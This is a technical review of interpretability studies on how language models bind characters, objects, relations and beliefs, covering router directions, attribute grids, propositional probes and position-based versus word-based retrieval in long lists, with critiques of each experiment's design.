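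The router could in principle be a similar mixture of two directions, one that records that the question is about a belief without affecting the answer, and another that affects the answer for some other reason. Removing the router would not rule this out, because the second direction may well be active in ordinary runs. But the second direction would have to make the model choose the believed colour whatever the colour is and wherever it appears in the text, which is already much of what the researchers claim the router does.

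### Is the router a pointer?

According to Prakash and colleagues, the last token of the prompt holds a pointer made of a character ID and an object ID. Steele and colleagues write that their router may be close to this pointer. If the model treats reality like another character, the pointer "Anna, cup" would match the address at "blue", and "reality, cup" would match the one at "red". Changing the router would then change the character ID in the pointer.

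The swaps don't show that the router works in this way. They change the residual vector at the question, which affects everything the model computes from it afterwards. Steele and colleagues say that a test of the queries and keys is still missing. To see what such a test could look for, let $r_R$ be the router's part of the last token's vector and $r_0$ the rest. Leaving aside normalisation, an attention head's score for an earlier token $s$ is

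$$q^{\top} k_s = (W_Q r_R)^{\top} k_s + (W_Q r_0)^{\top} k_s,$$

where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the head's query. If the router is a pointer, switching it from reality to belief should raise the first term for "blue" relative to "red" in the heads that fetch the colour. Changing this term alone, and leaving the residual vector as it was, should be enough to change the answer.

Alternatively, the model could fetch both colours and use the router to choose between them later. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), gives some reason to consider this. It used texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, followed by a neutral sentence such as "Consider the cup." At that last mention of the cup in Qwen2.5-3B, a probe recovered the real colour in 96% of cases and the painted one in 94%. Both colours also became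 more likely as outputs in the late layers, through different attention heads. But the neutral sentence doesn't specify a colour, so the model might still fetch only one when a question does.

The companion paper also finds that the router is not specific to beliefs. The researchers trained a subspace to control the choice of colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, then used it in others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale from 0 for a random subspace to 1 for one trained on the kind of context being tested, subspaces used in a new kind of context averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The model may therefore use the same few directions for "Anna believes" and "yesterday", though it could still write a different code into them for each.

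### Beliefs about beliefs

The answer to "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" depends on two characters and an object, but the lookback pointer contains only one character and one object. Steele and colleagues found that base models of up to 32B failed such questions without worked examples and tended to give the real colour. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 9% to 94%.

The 7B and 14B base models could do the task when the prompt guided them through it. Worked examples helped the base models little, but a prompt that led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief raised accuracy to at least 99% at both sizes.

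The researchers also tried stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on these, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88% on the first kind of story, scored only 57–65% and answered mostly according to the order in which the text mentioned the two places. If the researchers had tested only the first kind of story, Llama would have seemed able to track nested beliefs in general.

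In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slot for ordinary beliefs had 90% as much effect on questions about second-order (nested) beliefs as on questions about ordinary ones, as one would expect if the slot holds only a colour. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, the router for the nested belief had no effect on questions about the ordinary belief, and vice versa. Each result comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues treat both as preliminary.

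### Belief heads

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports that a few attention heads control whether a model answers with a fact or with someone's belief. Mechanist is an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one example, the model has learned in training that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and the prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model then completes a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

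To find the heads, Mechanist measured how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to each of the model's parameters. It ranked the heads by the sensitivity of their parameters, excluded those that mattered strongly for plain factual questions, and set the output of the remaining candidates to zero. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. Random guessing would score 50%, because the test compares the right answer with only one wrong answer.

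| Heads removed | Accuracy on the belief | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 86% → 34% | 78% → 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | rises to 100% | 78% → 21% |

Removing random heads changed little, so these heads do affect which answer the model gives. It is harder to justify calling them belief heads, because Los Angeles is the only candidate answer in the prompt and the model can answer the question about James by copying it. Steele and colleagues block this shortcut by putting two colours in the text. The head in layer 4 may help the model copy from the prompt, and the other three may stop it from copying when the question is about the facts. If so, removing those three would make the model repeat "Los Angeles" in both cases, which is close to what happened.

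The effect is also spread across more heads in some larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, Mechanist had to remove 25 heads to disrupt the factual answers. Because the fact comes from training, the experiment doesn't show how a model separates two states when both come from the story.

### One object at a time

The stories used by Steele and colleagues do include both states, but each has only one object. A model could ignore the word "cup" and still answer every question correctly using only the pairs Anna-blue and reality-red, as in the story of Maxi and his mother. The results are therefore evidence about how a model connects a point of view with a state, but not about how it uses the object to find that state.

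The stories about belief and reality test the character role only in part, because Anna is the only one with a belief. The router could therefore stand for "Anna" or for "what someone believes". A story in which Anna believes the cup is blue and Ben believes it is green could distinguish these possibilities. If the router stands for a particular character, copying it from a question about Ben into one about Anna should change the answer from "blue" to "green".

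The companion paper includes some texts with two objects. In one, the cup is really blue and the bowl is really red, but a painting shows the cup as green and the bowl as brown. Steele and colleagues found a direction that distinguished the painting from reality at the word "cup", and it also worked at "bowl", with an accuracy of 88–100%. The code for the painting therefore doesn't depend on the object. In similar tests, the vector for an object in a particular context was close to the sum of one part for the object and another for the context. A model could use two such parts as the halves of a pointer.

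The link between an object and its colours was harder to find. At the word for one object, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, by 7 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 9 in Pythia-2.8b. This difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Qwen still answered 85% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% from guessing, so it probably retrieves the colour from the story instead of storing it with the latest mention of the object.

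These tests with two objects involve a painting instead of a character's belief, and the researchers used only probes and the model's answers, not swaps. All four colours in the example are also different, so a model that had stored only pairs could match them by colour and still answer correctly.

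## Looking up an attribute by entity and relation together

Suppose a model reads that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, it needs both the person and the relation from the question, because "Jose" alone could lead to Austin or Berlin, and "lives" alone to Perm or Berlin. Questions about two characters and two objects have the same structure, but this example doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

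Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who had earlier found ordering IDs, used texts of this kind in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (ACL 2026). Each text describes three entities and links each to four attributes by four different relations. The texts cover five domains.

| Domain | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | products | manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in |
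| Cities | people | birthplace, home, loved city, disliked city |
| Jobs | people | current job, dream job, previous job, disliked job |
| Relationships | people | spouse, child, teacher, boss |
| Objects | people | created, bought, sold, favourite |

The researchers filled in templates with random words and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as 1,000 short narratives for each domain. They then studied how Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B represent these narratives.

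### The proposed grid

The researchers propose that a model numbers the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them, then stores both numbers at the token for the attribute. The attributes of Sean and Jose therefore form a grid, with entities along one side and relations along the other.

| | Birthplace (1) | Home (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (1) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose (2) | Austin | Berlin |

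So "Berlin" holds "entity 2, relation 2", and "Austin" holds "entity 2, relation 1". The researchers call each combination a cell. Prakash and colleagues proposed the same kind of address for the restaurant story, although one number per sentence would have been enough there. In this text all four combinations occur, and a single number for each person's part of the text can't distinguish Jose's birthplace from his home.

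### Reading the two indices

To look for the indices, the researchers paired the residual vector $h$ at each attribute token in layer 15 with the attribute's entity and relation indices. They then used partial least squares (PLS) regression, which finds a few directions along which the vectors and the indices vary together most strongly. Principal component analysis, which they had used for ordering IDs, ignores the indices.

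If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the directions found, $Wh$ gives the token's coordinates along them, and a linear formula turns these coordinates into predicted indices. The researchers measured the fit as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true index, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

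In both models and all five domains, the fit levelled off at nearly perfect with two to five directions, out of the 4,096 dimensions in each vector. The indices were easiest to read in layers 10 to 20. When the researchers plotted the attributes along the two strongest directions, one direction separated the entities and the other separated the relations.

A simple count of attributes could not produce this fit. If the model numbered the twelve attributes from 1 to 12 as they appeared, a linear formula based on that number would predict the entity index well ($R^2$ of about 0.9) but the relation index badly ($R^2$ of about 0.1), because the relation index restarts at 1 with each new entity.

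The regression also worked when the researchers replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27. They conclude that the model encodes the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. But a regression with several directions can often fit labels that are out of order too, so a scrambled sequence such as 3, 1, 4, 2 would have been a better test.

### Moving attributes across the grid

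To test whether the models use the indices, the researchers edited the vectors and asked indirect questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is Jose's home, Berlin. The question doesn't state the relation, so the model has to infer it from the example. The researchers avoided direct questions such as "Jose is now living in?" because a model can answer them by finding similar wording in the story and copying the next word. Ordinary questions about beliefs are direct, so a model that uses the grid to answer the researchers' questions could still answer belief questions partly by matching words.

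In the first experiment, the researchers edited the vector at an attribute such as "Berlin" in the story and then asked the question whose answer is "Berlin". They chose 10,000 target points $p$ across the plane of the two strongest directions and changed the vector to

$$h^{*} = h + \alpha W^{\top}(p - Wh),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They recorded the model's logit for "Berlin", the raw score that it gives the word as a possible answer. Each attribute scored highest near the centre of its own cell, and its score fell smoothly with distance. When the researchers marked which attribute scored highest at each point, the plane divided into regions that mostly matched the grid.

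These regions are less informative than they look. The edit is zero when $p$ is where the vector already lies, and it grows with distance. If larger edits simply did more damage, every attribute would still score highest in its own cell. The researchers also give $\alpha$ as −0.4, which in this formula would move the vector away from the target, although the sign may just be a mistake. It would be more convincing to move "Berlin" into the cell for Sean's home and ask where Sean lives.

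The second experiment addresses part of this problem. The researchers changed the attribute vectors by increasing amounts along the grid's directions, and accuracy fell sharply. Comparable changes along random directions hardly affected it. The models therefore depend on something in the grid's directions. The researchers report only accuracy, so the wrong answers could be other attributes of the same person, attributes of other people under the same relation, or words unrelated to either.

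### Changing one index in the question

The researchers propose that the model answers a question by finding two indices in parallel and then matching them to an attribute in the story. In the example, it gets the relation index 2 from "Perm" and the entity index 2 from "Jose". It combines these at the last token and looks for the attribute with the same two indices.

If this is right, changing one index in the question should move the answer one cell along the grid. To change a relation index from $j$ to $j+1$, the researchers computed the average difference between the two in the coordinates of the grid,

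$$s_{j \to j+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(Wh_{j+1}^{k} - Wh_{j}^{k}\right),$$

and added $\alpha W^{\top}s_{j \to j+1}$ to the vector. They did the same for entity indices. In one text, a table comes from Australia, while a brush comes from China but its design comes from France. The example in the question pairs the table with Australia, so the right answer for the brush is "China". After the researchers moved the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2, the model favoured "France".

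The researchers changed the relation index at the example's attribute, the entity index at the entity in the question, and each index at the last token. In both models, every change lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected answer. This is the best evidence in the study for lookup by two keys, because the researchers could change one key without changing the other. The result is also more specific than the damage in the earlier experiment, since the attribute whose logit rises is the one expected from the grid.

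The results are changes in logits, not shares of answers that switched, so they can't be compared directly with the IIA values in the belief experiments. The researchers also searched for a value of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.6, which could overstate the effect if they chose it on the same questions they used to measure the effect.

In the appendix, the researchers looked for the attention heads involved. They compared the story of Sean and Jose with a version that swaps each man's two cities, so Jose comes from Berlin and lives in Austin. In both versions the question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and the answer is "Berlin", but in the second version Perm and Berlin are birthplaces. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the second version into the first. Because the answer is the same word in both, copying the output of a head that carries only the word should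 make little difference.

Replacing the outputs of a fairly small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, with their averages reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to random heads. The researchers did not work out what each head does, so it is still unclear which heads form the pointer and which match it with the address.

### Order or meaning

The relation index may encode a relation's meaning rather than its position. In the published examples of the main texts, the four relations in a domain always come in the same order for the first entity, so "manufactured in" is always relation 1 and "banned in" is always relation 4. A regression that predicts the number 4 could be relying on either the order of introduction or the fact that the sentence is about a ban.

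The researchers tried to separate order from meaning with texts in which some relations have similar meanings. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. When the researchers projected the four jobs into the grid's subspace, coach and editor were similar to each other, and so were guard and student. The similarities changed accordingly in other texts, where three relations were alike and one was different. A random subspace showed the pattern less clearly. The researchers conclude that the subspace contains information about meaning as well as indices.

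The researchers also shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, while the first entity still introduced the relations in the usual order. A regression trained on the original texts could predict the indices in the shuffled ones with an $R^2$ of around 0.8, and vice versa. The relation index is therefore not just a count of the attributes since the last entity. But shuffling changes neither a relation's meaning nor its position in the order the first entity introduced, so the index could encode either.

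This objection applies less to the entity index, because the entities are random words and the same name can come first in one text and third in another. To make the evidence for the relation index equally convincing, the researchers would have to vary the order in which the relations appear for the first entity.

### New domains and patterns

A regression trained on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. The researchers suggest that each domain has its own version of the grid, shifted to a different place in the vector space. They corrected for this shift by adding the average difference between the two domains' vectors before predicting the indices, which improved the fit considerably.

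However, they computed a separate difference for each cell:

$$\Delta^{(e,r)} = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{1}^{(e,r)} - h_{2}^{(e,r)}\right],$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are vectors from the two domains. To choose the right correction for "Berlin", one already has to know that it belongs in cell "2, 2". Adding that correction moves the average vector for the cell to exactly where the regression expects it, so the prediction should improve even if the two domains arrange their cells differently. In some cases, the correction alone gave better predictions than the uncorrected vector, and the researchers acknowledge that it may contain information about the indices. A single correction for the whole domain would have been a fairer test.

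The researchers also varied which relations a text includes for each entity. In one of 13 patterns, Lee has a birthplace and a home, Rick has a loved and a disliked city, and Ian has a birthplace and a disliked city. Within each pattern, the regression predicted the indices with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. It also worked when descriptions of other entities came between facts about the same entity.

The results differed for the simplest patterns, where no two entities share a relation and the relation alone identifies the attribute. A single direction was enough to predict both the entity index and the relation index. Regressions trained on complex patterns could predict only the relation index in the simple ones. In the restaurant stories, each character likewise uses a different container, so if a model drops or merges an index it doesn't need, those stories are a poor place to look for a two-part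 address.

The evidence for the grid is weaker in real documents. The researchers labelled texts from Re-DocRED, a dataset for extracting relations from documents, by the order in which their relations appear. The regression did better on the 50 texts most similar to its training texts than on less similar ones. Biographies often give a birth date, a nationality and a profession in that order, so here too the regression may have learned what the relations mean.

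### Propositional probes

An earlier method could read several attributes per person from a model, but only by pairing each one with the person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used texts about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. For example, Carol lives in Italy, likes apples and works as a secretary. They tried to recover all six facts from the vectors of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2.

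The method first uses linear probes to find the tokens that stand for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. It then links each attribute to the name with the highest binding similarity, a score for how strongly two tokens belong together. The attribute's type determines the relation, because a country can only be where someone lives and an occupation can only be someone's work.

To find the binding similarity, the researchers first erased the links in texts about two people and two countries. They moved the binding vectors of the two people to their midpoint and did the same for the countries, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered adding a small vector $x$ to one person and $y$ to that person's country, and subtracting the same vectors from the other pair. If $F(x,y)$ is the average probability of a correct answer, then

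$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

shows which directions at the person and at the country restore the link when combined. The strongest 50 directions in $H$, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange the partners of two people. From these directions $U$ and their strengths $S$, the researchers computed the similarity of two tokens with vectors $z_s$ and $z_t$ as

$$d(z_s, z_t) = z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} z_t.$$

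The table shows how often the method recovered all six facts and nothing else, compared with asking the model about each one.

| Texts | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26% | 40% |

The researchers trained the probes only on templates, and many of the probes' errors on the stories were small. The share of facts that the probes' list and the correct list had in common averaged 99%, 90% and 78%. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the model's own answers were completely right in only 7% of cases, but the probes still scored 98%. The links between people and their attributes can therefore remain intact when the model gives wrong answers.

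This method could link both Phoenix and Perm to Sean, but since both are cities, it could not determine which is his home. In a belief story, it could link blue and red to Anna but not to the right objects. It would also need a link from each colour to an object, and Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to later work. Even with one link per attribute, the similarity did not clearly separate the second person from a third, although swaps in the same directions worked.

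Dai and colleagues compared the two methods on texts that state the jobs and genders of two people, such as a male nurse and a female CEO. When the genders went against stereotypes, their method linked them to the right jobs 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for the propositional probes and 56% for asking the model. But this task uses only the entity index, so it doesn't test the grid itself. They also fitted their regression to labelled texts with the same template, whereas the probes' binding similarity came from texts about people and countries. In the published example, the genders come in the same order as the jobs, so order alone would give the right answer.

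### Matching on both keys

A small network trained from scratch provides clearer evidence of how a match on two keys can work. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, which learned to answer questions about entities and relations without error. The first layer writes an address and a separate payload at each fact. The address is roughly the sum of a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation:

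$$a(e,r) \approx u_e + v_r.$$

This sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the addresses. In the second layer, attention heads compare a query with the addresses and fetch the payload whose address matches. Changing the address made the network give a wrong answer from elsewhere in the text, as expected if the network finds facts by their addresses.

Because the address is a sum, a fact about the right person but the wrong relation still partly matches. The network shows that training can produce this kind of lookup, and that attention can do it in one step once the addresses exist. A large model trained on ordinary text may do the lookup differently.

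Results on tables suggest that a model can lose track of either the entity or the relation while keeping the other. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026), researchers asked three models for a single value from a table, such as Bob's salary. Writing the table column by column instead of row by row lowered accuracy by 42 to 54 percentage points for tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, but raised it by 35 to 59 points for tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

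The layout of the text also affected which key the models got wrong, even though the question and the facts stayed the same. When the text listed the facts row by row, models increasingly chose the wrong column as the tables got wider. When it listed them column by column, they increasingly chose the wrong row as the tables got longer.

### From relations to objects

The grid could represent a belief story with the character as the entity, the object as the relation, and the state as the attribute. In the story where Anna and Ben each saw a cup and a box, a question about Anna and the box would point to cell "1, 2".

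The first difficulty is that an object is a participant in the story, whereas a relation such as "lives in" describes how participants are connected. The model learned the meaning of "lives in" during training, and if the relation index partly encodes meaning, it may not extend to a cup and a box that have just appeared in a story. The entity index is a better comparison for the object's half of the address, but no experiment on the grid had two entity indices at the same token.

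A belief also includes a relation, such as colour in "Anna believes the cup is blue". Experiments usually keep this relation the same, so the model can ignore it. If Anna had beliefs about both the colour and the location of the cup and the box, the model would need three keys to answer a question (character, object and relation), one more than the grid has.

Each attribute in these texts also belongs to exactly one cell, so the attribute identifies that cell by itself. A model that linked Berlin separately to Jose and to "home" could answer correctly by finding the city linked to both. Ruling this out would require texts that reuse the same cities across people and relations. For example, Sean could come from Berlin and live in Perm, while Jose comes from Perm and lives in Berlin. The two mentions of "Berlin" would then need different addresses, and editing one should change the answer about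 only one man.

The cells also never change. Jose lives in Berlin throughout the text, but in a story about beliefs, someone may repaint the cup after Anna leaves. The model would then have to keep the old colour for Anna and use the new one for anyone who saw the change. Nobody in the texts is wrong about the facts, so the experiments don't test whether a model could give reality its own row, like another character.

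The texts also state every attribute outright, soon after naming its entity. It is unclear which cell, if any, a model would fill when a character forms a belief by watching someone else, as Carol does when she sees Anna paint the cup.

Some of the 13 patterns leave cells empty. Rick, for instance, has no stated birthplace. These empty cells are the closest the study comes to a case of ignorance, but the researchers only tested whether they could read the indices of attributes that were present. Asking where Rick comes from would show whether the model answers "unknown" or returns a city from a neighbouring cell.

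Dai and colleagues note that they did not study how a model assigns indices when an item changes roles, for example when an attribute in one sentence becomes the entity in the next. Beliefs about beliefs involve a similar change. In "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue", Ben is part of what Anna believes and also has a belief of his own.

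## Retrieving any one of three entities from long lists

Retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, but the restaurant stories and the texts about people's cities were too short to have much of a middle. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, released in October 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups. They found that models compensate in the middle by relying more on the words themselves.

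### Groups of three

Each group in these lists contains two or three entities with fixed roles. In the simplest of the ten tasks, every group pairs an object with the box it is in. The other nine use groups of three. In the music task, for example, John performs rock on the piano and Mary performs pop on the guitar. Other tasks involve drinks in a restaurant, laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries.

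Any member of a group can be the answer, and the question names the others. In the music task, the question can be who played pop on the guitar, what music Mary played on the guitar, or which instrument Mary played pop on. In the main belief experiments, by contrast, the answer always came last in its group.

### Three ways to find an answer

Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The researchers propose three mechanisms the model could use to answer the question "What does Tim love?"

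- **Positional:** the model works out that Tim is in the fourth group and returns the food from that group. Position here means the group's place in the list, as with an ordering ID, and not the number of tokens before it.
- **Lexical:** the model uses the word "Tim" itself and returns the food stored with it.
- **Reflexive:** the model uses a pointer that leads directly to the token "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only reaches backwards, although it seems redundant for a model to point to an answer it has apparently already found. Given "Tim loves tea", the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by storing the word "Tim" at "tea", because "Tim" comes first. To answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, it would have to store "tea" at "Tim", but it computes the vector at "Tim" before it has read "tea".

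The model solves this problem with a pointer to "Tim", which it creates at the "Tim" token and copies forward to "tea". When the question mentions "tea", the model fetches the pointer from "tea" in the list, passes it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim".

The researchers checked this by blocking attention from the word in the question to parts of the list. When the answer came before that word in its group, blocking attention to the word's earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the word, accuracy was still 90% with attention to every entity in the list blocked at all layers. This block prevents the model from using attention from the question word to identify its group, so the model can apparently find most of these answers from the word alone. However, other tokens in the question could still attend to the list.

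### One swap with four possible answers

To find out which mechanism a model uses, the researchers paired lists like these:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
| Second list | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

They copied the last token's vector from the second run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector contains "group 2", the model should answer "jam". If it contains the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original list. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

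"Pie" is ambiguous, because the vector could contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second list so that its answer was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". The model would still output "cod" if the vector contained the answer, but not if it contained a pointer, because the original list has no "cod" to point to. The model did not give the missing word after a swap at the chosen layer, although it did after a swap one layer later, so the vector at the chosen layer holds a pointer.

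### Order at the ends, words in the middle

The researchers ran the swaps on nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using the boxes and music tasks. They tested Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks. The pattern was similar across these models and tasks.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. When the vector pointed to the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers matched the prediction of the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The rest matched none of the three, but came mostly from groups close to the one the positional mechanism had selected. For example, a vector pointing to the tenth group might lead the model to an item from the ninth or eleventh.

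The 20% figure comes from swaps designed to make the mechanisms disagree, so it does not measure the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, where all the mechanisms lead to the same group. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others in Gemma-2-2b, the model consistently gave the answer they shared. When they removed the entities that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms needed, the model relied on position and often chose a neighbouring group.

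The weakness in the middle of the list grew as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler sentences to the same length. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. Information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

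### Why neighbouring groups get confused

The researchers trained classifiers to read a group's number from the model's vectors. The first and last groups were easy to recognise, but the vectors for the middle groups overlapped. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives a possible explanation for such overlaps.

Zhou used lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and measured how the last token's vector changes when the question switches from one fact to another. Averaged over many lists, this change can shift the model's answer to another position in the list. Adding it to a question about a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Adding random directions did so in at most 0.01% of cases.

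In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for neighbouring places in the order were closer together further down the list. The intended fact was also harder to reach when its vector had a close neighbour. To see why, suppose two such vectors are a distance $d$ apart and the model's state varies randomly around the right one with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The chance that it ends up closer to the wrong one is

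$$P(\text{closer to the neighbour}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 2% when $d = 4\sigma$, but 16% when $d = 2\sigma$.

The explanation fits the middle of the list better than the end. Zhou found that the first fact was by far the easiest to retrieve and that in most lists the last was only slightly easier than those before it. Gur-Arieh and his co-authors found strong positional effects at both ends. The two studies used different interventions and list lengths, which may account for the difference.

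Zhou also tested whether the model counts facts or people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions like one about Carol, the last token's vector was closer to the vector for the second fact in at least 96% of cases in all three models. This could mean that the model uses one number per event, but the pear is also the second food, so the vector could equally contain the ordering ID of the answer, as Prakash and colleagues propose for the restaurant stories.

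The prompt may affect how much neighbours interfere with each other. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that in Gemma models, removing an object from one box also affected the scores for other boxes, in a way that depended on position. There was little or no such effect when the prompt included two worked examples.

### Results for each answer position

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how likely a model is to choose each group after a swap. If the mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for group $i$ is

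$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional group, so neighbouring groups also receive some of the score. Its width $\sigma$ depends on that group's place in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of swaps, then tested the formula on combinations of groups they had left out of the fitting.

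The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2b on the music task with 20 groups. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

| Formula | Answer is the person (first) | Answer is the music (middle) | Answer is the instrument (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
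| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The columns differ as one would expect if each token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the answer is the person, both words in the question come after it in the group, so the formula needs the reflexive term but not the lexical one. When the answer is the instrument, both words come before it, so the formula needs only the lexical term. For the question "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", "Mary" comes before the answer in the group and "guitar" comes after it. The model can use "Mary" lexically and "guitar" reflexively, so dropping either term does less harm.

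A formula that always predicts the exact positional group gives every other answer zero probability, so it does worse than one that spreads the probability evenly. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.94, and the exact-position formula scored 0.53 to 0.56.

The researchers describe the average score of 0.95 as 95% agreement. The score compares probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of groups, and only among the possible answers in the list, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula could be accurate about Gemma's average behaviour and still fail to explain why Gemma gave a particular answer.

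### Positional encoding

How much a model relies on order versus words also depends on how it represents position. Most of the models described so far use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score reflects how far apart two tokens are. Some newer models handle position differently from layer to layer, for example by using no position embedding in some layers.

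In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models from eight families. Each list had 20 groups, and using all ten tasks with every possible answer position gave 29 kinds of question. They divided the share of positional answers by the combined share of lexical and reflexive ones. The table gives some of the results. Its percentages don't add up to 100 because some answers matched no mechanism and some swaps had no effect.

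| Model | Positional encoding | Positional (%) | Lexical (%) | Reflexive (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | same in all layers | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.85 |
| Gemma-2-27B | same in all layers | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same in all layers | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | varies by layer | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | varies by layer | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 0.34 |
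| Gemma-4-2B | varies by layer | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 0.28 |

All 13 models with the same encoding throughout had a ratio of at least 0.59, and all nine with a mixed encoding had a ratio of at most 0.53. This gap is small and appears only in the average over tasks. Enouen and Galhotra write that the 13 models rely primarily on position. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in each of them, but in nine of the 13 it was less common than the other two combined.

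These models also differ in their training data and size, so the comparison can't show that the encoding causes the difference. For better evidence, Enouen and Galhotra tested three small models, each with 665 million parameters, that other researchers had trained identically except for attention and positional encoding. One uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the other two, half of the layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. One of these two uses RoPE in every layer, and the other uses it only in the short-window layers.

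| | RoPE, full attention | RoPE, half the layers with a short window | RoPE only in short-window layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe reads the box's place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe reads the object in the box | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Finds one key among four, no shared words | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Finds one key among four, two shared words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
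| Returns all values for a key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |

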